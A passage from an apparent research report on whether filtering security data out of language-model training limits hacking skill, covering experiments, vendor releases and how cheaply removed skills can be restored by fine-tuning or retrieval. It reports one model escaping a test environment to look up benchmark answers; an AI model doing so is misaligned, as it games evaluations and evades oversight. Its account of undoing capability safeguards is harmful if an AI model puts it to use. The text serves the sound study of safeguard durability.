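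That second ratio is hard to reconcile with the biology experiment, in which document filtering outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The two teams tested for recovered knowledge differently. The medical experiment measured how well a model predicted general medical text, which can improve quickly as the model picks up vocabulary and style. The biology experiment used precise questions about a narrow field, which a model cannot answer from vocabulary alone. Medicine may also be too broad a subject for a document filter to keep out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical comparison with models of up to about a billion parameters and also found token filtering harder to undo than document filtering, by a factor of about two at the largest size.

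Rathi and Radford do not assume that filtering will keep becoming more effective as models get larger. A much more capable model might work out a dangerous skill from a handful of passages that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. In that case, filtering would become less effective beyond some model size.

### What researchers have tried with security text

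Finding security text in a large collection is feasible. *RedSage* (2026) trained a classifier to pick it out of a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens, using the same family of classifier as the biology pipeline. *RedSage* used the text to train a language model for security work, but a developer could use the same scores to remove it. A filter like Tencent's must also distinguish text that teaches attack from text that teaches defence, which the *RedSage* classifier did not need to do.

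One controlled pretraining study has filtered cybersecurity material. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) mainly propose storing each sensitive subject in its own module, which the developer can switch off for some users. To evaluate this method, they also trained models on filtered data. Their general collection combined educational web pages, research papers and program code. They added four smaller subjects that they could leave out one by one: virology, nuclear physics, the Lisp programming language and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity data consisted of research papers on security and cryptography, networking and operating systems. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion in the general collection.

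The researchers scored each filtered model on a subject by how much of its training an unfiltered model needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the filtered model matches the fully trained unfiltered model, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training. On the general collection, the filtered models averaged 0.99. In further runs, the researchers kept virology, removed the other three subjects and increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on everything else.

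Roland and colleagues offer an explanation for this trend that would also fit the medical results. Most of what a small model learns from a specialised paper is how written language works, and it can learn that from any other text. A larger model already knows how written language works and goes on to learn the subject itself, which it can get only from papers on that subject.

This is useful evidence that filtering has some effect in security too, but it falls far short of showing that filtering prevents hacking. The main results average over the removed subjects, so the effect on cybersecurity alone may be larger or smaller than they suggest. The publisher had also already sorted the cyber papers by category, so no filter had to find security knowledge in web pages and code, and any in the general collection presumably stayed in. This may matter a great deal, because when the researchers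 labelled only half of their documents and the unlabelled half of the sensitive text went into training, the filtered models reached 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack.

More importantly, the researchers measured how well a model predicts research papers. A model that has read no papers on operating-system security will be worse at guessing the next word of one, but it might be no worse at finding a mistake in an operating system. Roland and colleagues warn that where an unwanted ability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". They also do not know whether later training would preserve the separation.

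### Facts and skills

None of these studies measured whether a model could carry out a dangerous task. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and that causing harm with biology may take other abilities, such as using tools. The test is still informative, because someone who lacks the facts will probably not get far in a laboratory.

The equivalent test for security is less informative. WMDP has a cyber section, which the researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used to evaluate an unlearning method. They checked a sample of 128 questions by hand and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge at all. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file. Their model scored 58% to start with. If a safeguard reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left the rest alone, its score would be

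(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

or 30%. A developer who drove the score down to 25% would have removed knowledge that every system administrator needs. Even a perfect result of 30% would show only that the model had forgotten some answers.

ExploitBench, one of the tests that *Feyospace-v1* reports, divides exploiting a vulnerability into 16 stages that a program can check. The first is getting the software to run the faulty code, and the last is gaining full control over what the software executes. A model can know the flaw's catalogue number, severity and weakness type and still fail at most of these stages, because each depends on how the software responded to the previous attempt.

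Some apparent hacking skill is nevertheless recall. Researchers often test models on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Solutions to old challenges are widely available on the web. In *CTFusion* (2026), researchers told two models from 2025 to rely on their own reasoning rather than on anything they remembered about a challenge. Their success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). The difference is only 14 challenges, so chance may explain part of it. The instruction is also an imperfect test of recall, because a model may still use what it remembers and because the instruction discouraged searching the web for solutions as well. Still, if the figures are roughly right, filtering out published solutions would lower a model's score on this test by up to about three-tenths without making it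 less able to solve new challenges.

Suppose a user asks a model to attack a server that runs an old version of some program. A filter can remove the fact that this version has a published flaw, but the user can paste the public record of the flaw into the prompt. The model then has to turn that description into an attack that works on this particular server. No single document teaches this skill, so there is no obvious document to filter out.

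Rathi and Radford see the same problem in their own method. Their filter removes tokens about the subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at the dangerous task. The two sets of tokens overlap well enough in medicine, but in security, the most useful lesson for a future attacker might be a tutorial on how programs lay out their memory, with nothing in it that looks like an attack. Rathi and Radford say filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, but still consider it safer than relying on the safeguards available after training.

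A second reason to expect skills to be harder to keep out is that a skill that runs through many kinds of text can survive in the text left after filtering, unlike a fact that only a few papers state. For example, Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model by filtering a mixture of English and Spanish children's stories. The model's grasp of Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Spanish stories are easy to recognize, as is code in Lisp, the programming language that Roland's group removed, but exploit code is harder to pick out because it is written in the same languages as the software it attacks.

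Filtering may still affect a skill. A detailed exploit write-up shows many steps in order, and a model that has read thousands of them may be more likely to produce a complete sequence of its own. If filtering made complete exploits rare enough in a model's early attempts, reinforcement learning would have less to amplify, on Qu's account of how it works. A developer who also left exploit tasks out of the reinforcement learning might then get more from the two measures together than from either alone. The kind of practice seems to matter. *Feyospace-v1* compares models from the same family and finds that extra coding training sometimes improved and sometimes damaged their performance on capture-the-flag challenges, depending on whether it taught the security reasoning the challenges required.

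A direct test would train two identical models, one of them without security text, give both the same programming practice, and count how many of the 16 stages each completes. No published study appears to have done this, possibly mainly because of the cost. The starting model in *Feyospace-v1* never got beyond reproducing a vulnerability, which is in the second-lowest of the benchmark's five tiers. If an unfiltered model fails that early, a filter has almost no hacking ability to remove, so the experiment needs a pair of models that are already good at hacking. Only companies training full-sized products can currently afford those, so most of the direct evidence on filtering and hacking comes from their releases.

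## Can hacking skill be removed while coding skill stays?

Measurements that developers published in 2026 suggest that the choice of training data can reduce a model's hacking skill somewhat while leaving it very good at programming. In the one case where a developer compared versions trained with and without the security data, the loss of hacking skill was small. Newer models in the Kimi and Claude families were far better at exploiting vulnerabilities than older ones, even when the developer had kept offensive security tasks out of their training.

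### Removal, omission and active reduction

News reports often describe any model with limited hacking skill as "restricted", but developers have done at least three different things.

Moonshot and Tencent removed cyber material from data they would otherwise have trained on. In principle, a developer can measure the effect of the removal by comparing the model with a second version trained with the material left in.

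Anthropic did not deliberately train its Claude Opus 5 model in offensive cybersecurity skills. This avoids adding skill but does not remove any that the model gained in pretraining, which may have included any amount of security writing. The effect depends on how much skill the extra training would have added, which is hard to know without doing it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities. It did not say whether it used data filtering, unlearning or another method, so Opus 4.7's scores are not evidence for or against data curation.

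### What Moonshot measured

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of the company's earlier model, Kimi K3. Most of the additional training was reinforcement learning (RL) across hundreds of kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch by Maier (2026), reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the amount of this training increased. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material it had found in its mid-training data and RL environments, and left that material out of the version it meant to publish.

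Moonshot then gave both versions an internal test of writing exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual defences switched on. It had three attempts at each task to achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run whatever instructions an attacker chooses. Recent vulnerabilities suit such a test because a model is less likely to have read a published solution.

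The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The success rate fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, about nine-tenths of its former level. The success rate is more relevant to the owner of a vulnerable server, because an attacker who uses the released model still succeeds at most of these tasks.

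Allowing three attempts makes the reduction look smaller than it would on a single attempt. If every task were equally hard and each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to the two scores gives

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.905, so p ≈ 0.544

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.810, so p ≈ 0.425

On those assumptions, the removal reduced success on a single attempt by more than a fifth. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is a rough estimate. The reduction matters most for attackers who get one chance before someone notices them, since an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software can try again.

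### How firm is a gap of 9.5 points?

The difference between the two versions may amount to only two tasks. Moonshot's published scores on this test are 90.5%, 81.0% and 33.3% for its own models, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 57.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. To one decimal place, these match 19, 17, 7, 18 and 12 out of 21. The simplest explanation is that the test has 21 tasks. The number of tasks could also be a larger multiple of 21, but then it would be something of a coincidence that all five scores were whole numbers of twenty-firsts.

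If there were 21 tasks, the unfiltered version failed two and the released version failed four. If the removal had no effect and the six failures fell at random between the two versions, the released version would have at least four of them about one time in three. With 42 tasks and the same failure rates, the chance would still be about one in six.

The removal plausibly still had some effect on hacking, since filtering clearly weakened models on the removed subjects in the pretraining experiments on biology, medicine and research papers. But Moonshot's result is a poor guide to the size of that effect. Maier calls it "measurable but limited", and even "measurable" may be an overstatement. Running each version many times on each task and using a larger set of tasks would help to separate a real effect from luck.

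The same small numbers also matter for judging whether the removal achieved its purpose, which Constantin describes as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On this test, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version scored below it. If there were 21 tasks, the removal turned a one-task lead into a one-task deficit.

Nobody had independently verified these figures at the launch, according to The Indian Express, and no outsider has confirmed them since. An outside evaluator would want to repeat the test and check that the models could not look up answers, because Constantin reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August and searched online for a benchmark's answers.

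### The missing coding comparison

K3.1 Pro is strong at programming. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3.

However, Moonshot gave these scores only for the released version. Without the unfiltered version's coding scores, readers can't tell whether the removal was selective. If the unfiltered version had scored 66% on Terminal-Bench, the removal would have reduced hacking skill and left coding skill almost unchanged. If it had scored 73%, both skills would have fallen by about a tenth, and the removal would have produced a weaker model overall.

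The two versions may also have differed in more than their data. Maier points out that the launch post contains no information on training data or computing. If Moonshot did not replace the text and tasks it removed, the released version had less training, which could explain part of the difference. Moonshot also removed the mid-training text and the RL tasks together, so the result cannot show which mattered more. That would be useful to know, because leaving out a set of practice tasks is much easier than finding security passages scattered through a large body of code.

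IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights in November, gives a fuller set of scores, which show that K3.1 Pro's coding skill is uneven. It had the highest score of the six models listed on SWE Marathon, at 51.7%, but scored only 31.5% on Program Bench, where Opus 5.5 scored 65.0%. The removal may or may not have contributed to the weaker results.

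Some outside evidence suggests that general skill rose. Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, including whether users confirm that a task is finished and whether the model's commands cause errors. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Its terminal commands were 7.9% more reliable than the average model's, while K3's were 4.5% less reliable. The removal may have reduced some of K3.1 Pro's general skill, but it did not stop the model from becoming a better agent than K3.

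### Most of the improvement came without the security data

Comparing K3 with its successor is more informative than comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because the difference is much larger. Of 21 tasks, K3 solved 7, the filtered K3.1 Pro solved 17, and the version trained with the security data solved 19. Training from which Moonshot says it had removed security material therefore accounts for ten of the twelve additional tasks.

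K3 was available by July, about three months before K3.1 Pro. If skill grew steadily over those months, removing the security data would have set the model back by about two weeks. This is a crude estimate from a very small test, but the true delay would have to be many times longer for removal to be a lasting barrier.

General training may have helped so much because it included hundreds of kinds of long tasks, and a model that fails partway through one long task will improve with training on others. Irregular, the outside testing company, had already concluded that K3 lagged the best closed models in reliability over long operations more than in basic security knowledge. A joint test by British and American government evaluators supports this conclusion. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while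 the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

In Moonshot's test, withholding further security data mostly did not stop a model with some hacking skill from gaining more. This does not show that a model could learn to hack from general programming alone. K3.1 Pro was built from K3, whose pretraining was already complete, so Moonshot's filtering could not remove what K3 had learned from that text. K3 could already write some exploits, and on Qu's account of reinforcement learning, practice should help most in such cases because training can make an occasional success more frequent. Filtering security material from the start of pretraining might have a larger effect, but no developer has published that comparison for a model of this quality.

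Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of security-related data. The company has not said how it identified such data or how much it removed. If half the security material stayed in, the difference between the two versions would understate what careful filtering could do. Roland and colleagues saw this happen when they labelled only half of their sensitive text.

### Models with and without security training

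Another way to approach the question is to compare models from different companies, although these differ in many ways besides their training data. The scores below are percentages from IT之家's report.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
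| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 42.3 | – | – | 85.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 | – |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are public tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes ExploitBench as a set of 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Models earn credit for each stage they complete on the way to an exploit. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 tasks from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel.

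Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, and Moonshot removed security data from K3.1 Pro, yet K3.1 Pro scored higher on all three exploit tests. K3.1 Pro is also much better at programming, as measured by Terminal-Bench. General skill can evidently outweigh a difference in security training, at least when the gap in general skill is this large.

DeepSeek's model scored almost the same as GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench but solved many more of Moonshot's exploit tasks. It also solved slightly more of them than K3.1 Pro, despite a far lower coding score. This would not happen if coding skill determined hacking skill. DeepSeek's model and GLM-5.3 could differ in security training, in how well they handle low-level software, or in their luck on a small test. On DeepSWE, another coding test, DeepSeek's model scored 77.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 66.9%, so part of the explanation may be that "coding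 skill" is several skills.

K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are nearly equal on Terminal-Bench, but Opus 5.5 is well ahead on both public exploit tests. This gap is weak evidence that removing security data weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skill more than its coding skill, because K3 showed the same pattern before Moonshot announced any removal. The Decoder reports an ExploitBench score of 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for leading US models, although K3 was competitive on general tests.

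The Decoder's proposed explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would also be a choice of data, though not one intended to remove hacking skill. Those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's safety classifiers block such requests, so K3 could have learned Claude's programming skill without its exploit skill. If this unproven hypothesis is true, K3.1 Pro's improvement suggests that such a gap does not last long once a company trains the model further on other data.

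### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent filtered more selectively than Moonshot, because it kept material on finding and repairing flaws. Sunil and Baptista report that it removed material on attacking systems and on reverse engineering, which is working out how a program operates from its compiled form alone. Attackers use reverse engineering to look for flaws in commercial software, and defenders use it to learn what malware does.

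Tencent's evidence that this worked is thin so far. Sunil and Baptista report that the company's own specialists tested Hy4 and saw nothing to suggest "higher risks" of the model helping someone hack software or get past its defences. Without a stated comparison, "higher" could mean higher than Tencent's previous model, rival open models or a web search, which are very different standards. A model can also pass such a test because it is weak in general. Tencent would need to compare Hy4 with a version trained with the excluded material to show that the exclusion made the difference.

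At the launch on 4 November, Tencent promised to publish the weights and a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, "in the coming days". The most useful figures would be separate scores for finding, repairing and exploiting flaws. If Tencent's distinction holds up, Hy4 should do well at the first two and badly at the third. Otherwise, the three scores should rise and fall together, because the model would be using the same understanding of the software for each task.

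### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's models provide some evidence that a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being as good at exploiting them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and tested it against Mythos 5, its most capable model, which it has withheld from general release. The test measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities and then exploits them with little human direction. It is built on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously checks open-source software for bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at close to Mythos 5's rate but was considerably worse at developing exploits.

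Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different skills. To find a flaw, a model has to notice that the code does something its programmer did not intend, such as reading past the end of a list. Good programmers do this whenever they review code. To exploit the flaw, the model has to use it to gain control over the program, and modern software has defences against this. ExploitBench leaves several of them on, including one that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory and another that detects certain kinds of overwriting. Getting past them requires many steps that depend on one another, and programmers seldom practise anything similar. Ordinary coding data might therefore teach a model to find flaws, while specialised data might matter more for exploits.

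Anthropic uses ExploitBench for much the same reason. Its stages show whether a model only reached the flaw, crashed the program or built a complete exploit. A single pass-or-fail score would not distinguish a model that never understood the flaw from one that failed at the last defence.

Anthropic's system cards also report a test on the web browser Firefox 147. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. All the trials used one version of one program, so these percentages are a less precise measure of general hacking skill than they appear. A model that can get past one obstacle in Firefox may succeed there repeatedly and still struggle with other programs.

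Anthropic presents the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as deliberate. According to SecurityWeek, the company says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks and that the model's gains are a by-product of broader improvement. If that is right, a developer can choose training tasks that keep a model good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. This would be a better result for data curation than Moonshot's.

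### Other explanations for the gap

Leaving deliberate cyber training out of Opus 5 can explain the difference between the models only if Mythos 5 had such training. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the earlier Mythos Preview for hacking. If the same is true of Mythos 5, the omission cannot account for the difference. If Anthropic did give Mythos 5 offensive tasks, they might account for some of it. Without a clear statement about Mythos 5's training, comparing the two models cannot show how much leaving out cyber training achieved.

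The models also differ in other ways. SecurityWeek describes Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the publicly available model built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Cheaper models are often smaller, so Mythos 5 may simply be better at hard problems, though Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes.

At first sight, a general advantage seems unable to explain why the two models are close at finding flaws and far apart at exploiting them. But it can, because small differences in reliability accumulate over a long task. Suppose a model completes each step of a task with probability q and has to complete n steps in a row. It then succeeds with probability qⁿ. If an exploit took 16 steps, these values of q would reproduce the Firefox results:

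| Model | Success per step | Success over 3 steps | Success over 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 63.4% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only about three percentage points per step in this example. They are nine points apart on a three-step task, which might be finding a flaw, and 36 points apart on the 16-step exploit. The example is artificial, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often go back and retry. But it produces the pattern Anthropic reports without assuming that either model lacks any particular kind of training.

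The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5, which is another reason for caution. This result may be consistent with Anthropic's, because a test that combines several kinds of work could give more weight to finding flaws, which Opus 5 can do, and less to writing the hardest exploits. Attackers can also often use stolen passwords or a published exploit instead of writing a new one for a well-defended browser. If Opus 5 is almost as useful as Mythos 5 in a complete operation, its weakness on Firefox protects fewer people than one would expect from the percentages.

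Researchers could isolate the effect of leaving out offensive tasks by making two copies of a model before its final training and giving those tasks to only one. Both copies would get the same amount of other practice. Comparing two finished products sold at different prices is a poor substitute for this experiment. Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could run it on a model good enough to make the result interesting.

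### What the newer Claude models gained anyway

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 avoids one of these problems. Anthropic trained neither model deliberately for offensive cyber work, so a change of policy cannot explain why the later model was about six times as likely to produce a working Firefox exploit. The improvement covers more than half the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5:

(52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 / 79.6 ≈ 0.55

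On this test, the improvement from one Opus model to the next was larger than the remaining gap that Anthropic attributes to its restraint. This supports the view that hacking skill grows along with reasoning and coding. Together, this result and Moonshot's figures make it hard to argue that a developer could hold hacking skill steady by leaving out the obvious training tasks while improving everything else.

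Some of the gain may still have come from security-related material, because a company can leave out deliberate cyber training and yet have security tasks in its data. Moonshot found some in a mixture it regarded as general, and Anthropic could have had a similar problem with Opus 5 without knowing it. Collections of programming tasks contain real bug reports, many of which concern vulnerabilities. If the later model practised on more of these, some of its apparent general progress would have come from accidental security training, which a careful developer could remove. Counting the security-related tasks in each model's training would help to separate this effect from general progress, but Anthropic has not published such a count.

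Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, appears to continue the trend. In the scores that IT之家 reports, it beat Fable 5.1 on both public exploit tests. This is surprising because Anthropic sells Fable as its stronger line, but safeguards may explain it. The table lists both models "with fallback", which in Anthropic's products means that another model takes over when a safeguard blocks a request. Fable 5's safeguards are stricter than Opus 5's, so if safeguards were active in these tests, Fable 5.1's scores may understate what the underlying model can do. The comparison is also weak evidence about omission unless Anthropic applied the same training policy to Opus 5.5 as to Opus 5.

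A developer who wants to keep hacking skill below a fixed level would therefore have to remove more of it with each new model, since general improvements keep adding to it. Moonshot has chosen a rule that is easier to follow. Maier reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the level Moonshot allows rises as those models improve. Moonshot says the released K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 76.2% The Decoder gave for leading US models when they were well ahead of K3, although the tests may have used different settings.

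## Can the missing skill be added back after release?

Researchers have restored most of what filtering kept out of models in medicine and protein biology, using very little computing. Someone can train the model further on the missing material, which changes its weights, or supply the material while the model works, by putting documents in the prompt or giving the model a search tool. No published study seems to have measured either method on a model filtered to limit hacking, but both are probably easier in security because so much of the material is public.

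### Measuring durability

A safeguard is durable if undoing it takes a lot of data and computing. To measure this, researchers train one model on filtered data and another on everything, and record how well the unfiltered model predicts text on the removed subject. They then fine-tune the filtered model on that subject and count how many tokens it needs to catch up:

N = the smallest n for which L_filtered(n) ≤ L_unfiltered

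Here L_filtered(n) is the filtered model's loss after n tokens of fine-tuning, and L_unfiltered is the unfiltered model's loss. Dividing one safeguard's N by another's shows how many times as long the first lasts. Larger models need more compute per token, so some researchers report the compute or its price instead.

How quickly a model regains the skill depends on how well the attacker trains it. To make their test fair, Glarou and Jaggi tried several training settings on each model and counted only the fastest. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the durability O'Brien and colleagues measured in their biology models comes from the missing knowledge at all. If they are right, a model that recovers slowly in one test may recover faster under a cleverer attack.

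N also leaves out the effort of finding suitable text, and it varies widely between experiments. The effect of document filtering lasted for about 100,000 tokens of further training in Glarou and Jaggi's largest medical model, 92 million in the biology experiment by Shilov and colleagues, and around 300 million in O'Brien's. The subjects, models and tests all differed, so none of these figures is a usable estimate for hacking. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. For example, Shilov's group found that a model recovered from unlearning after 13 million tokens, about a seventh of the number needed to recover from strict filtering.

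### Training a model against a subject

Filtering only withholds text, so a model can still learn some of the subject from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, also uses the removed documents as negative examples. They tested it on medicine, in models of up to 1.03 billion parameters.

The researchers used a classifier to rank educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked pages, which held 20% of all tokens. They trained the models normally on the rest, but after every 50 training steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on a text, which makes that text less probable, the opposite of an ordinary training step.

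Training software keeps running averages of recent changes to the weights, and the researchers kept separate averages for the two kinds of step. When both kinds shared one set, the models scored far worse on medicine by the end of pretraining, and their biology scores also fell much more. But nearly all of the extra damage in medicine disappeared within the first few steps of retraining, so a low score at release is a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

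The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, restoring the missing skill took more than 20 times as much retraining with DETER as with document filtering alone, compared with three times as much in the smallest. The researchers used somewhat different settings for the largest model, but the ratio was already 13.5 in a model half that size. General ability hardly changed, though performance in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, fell slightly more than under document filtering.

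However, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. With every method, the model caught up within the retraining budget the researchers allowed. DETER's advantage also depends on the test. When the researchers continued retraining well past the point where the models caught up, the DETER model remained worse at medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents, but it matched the one trained with token filtering.

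Glarou and Jaggi mention cyber misuse as a reason for their work but did not test their method on it, and the method might be harder to use there. Gradient ascent on an exploit write-up would make everything in it less probable, including the ordinary code. They tried suppressing only the medical tokens, which did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology but made the safeguard easier to undo. A developer suppressing exploits would face the same trade-off with programming, the skill most customers pay for.

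### Restoring filtered protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a protein's amino acid sequence much as a text model predicts words. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data because the models might help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins that had been left out.

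Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured how well a model predicts the effects of mutations by comparing its ranking with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

The filtered models recovered at every size, although larger ones needed more computing. Catching up at predicting viral sequences took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) for models with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 for those with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for those with 3 billion. Renting the computing for the 3-billion-parameter models would cost $47 to $79. Larger models learned faster but had more to catch up on. They also needed a larger share of their original training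 data, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in text models. It is therefore unclear whether a filter on a much larger model would be proportionally harder to undo.

Filtering left almost no lasting disadvantage. When the researchers gave the restored 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one the same further training on mutation data, the two models scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

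A filtered model could also recover part of the lost skill without training on anything from the excluded category. Training the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. If hacking works similarly, a customer who retrains a filtered model on harmless programming tasks might accidentally restore some of its hacking skill.

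Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one full run of retraining on O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter biology models would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable collection of text. At the prices they use for the protein models, the retraining that undid DETER would cost a few cents, so a 20-fold increase still leaves the cost trivial at that size.

### How much a little security data adds

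The *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an existing model can gain from security data. Alibaba's security laboratory started with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It trained the model first on 5 billion tokens of security material, then on about 300,000 instruction examples, and finally by reinforcement learning on about 120,000 prompts, 70% of them about security. The 5 billion tokens are about one three-thousandth of the 15 trillion that the report gives for Meta's Llama models.

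After the security skill was added, the average score on 15 security tests rose from 72.01% to 81.04%. The average on 35 general tests fell only slightly, from 73.31% to 72.54%.

About three-quarters of the improvement came from three tests on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. The largest gain, from 25.41% to 73.39%, was in identifying attack techniques described in a report. On the computer-security part of a widely used general exam, the score rose only from 81% to 83%. The reinforcement learning included practice at two of the three tasks with large gains, identifying attack techniques and matching vulnerabilities to weakness types, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the form of the task.

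Most of the 15 tests are multiple-choice, and none requires the model to break into anything. XekRung shows that someone can add security knowledge to a finished model. It does not show how quickly a filtered model would regain that knowledge, because Zeng and colleagues do not describe Qwen3-8B as filtered. A filtered model might gain more from the same data because it would have more to learn.

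Some of Alibaba's data came from its own products and logs, which an outsider could not easily copy. But the collection also included public technical articles, demonstration exploits and repositories with repaired vulnerabilities. Any group retraining an open model would start with much of the same material.

### Supplying information while the model works

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the prompt contains it, as O'Brien's filtered models did when given the right abstract. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models search their own pretraining collections while answering a general-knowledge exam. For the largest model tested, this helped as much as pretraining with 2.88 times the compute, and smaller models benefited more. A filtered model might benefit more than these models did when searching documents on the removed subject,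 because it would not have trained on them.

Some developers are now training models to rely on looking things up. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained to hold few facts, and reports that this helped them find and use evidence from Wikipedia. *Search From the Start* (2026) had a model practise writing search queries throughout pretraining and found that the benefit survived later training. If this approach becomes common, keeping facts out of a model's weights will matter less, because models will be good at looking up what they lack.

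Public records of known vulnerabilities often contain the facts an attacker needs. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which agents using GPT-4, a model from 2023, exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given the public descriptions. It also says that agents generally do much worse without documents or detailed prompts. *AXE* (2026) lists several newer systems that try to turn a public vulnerability entry into a working exploit automatically.

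Documents were not always enough, at least for agents in 2025. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) screened 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real vulnerabilities in web software. They depended heavily on the guidance they received and did badly when information was incomplete. They also found it easier to run exploit code than to trigger the flaw in a particular installation, which requires working out how that installation differs from the one described.

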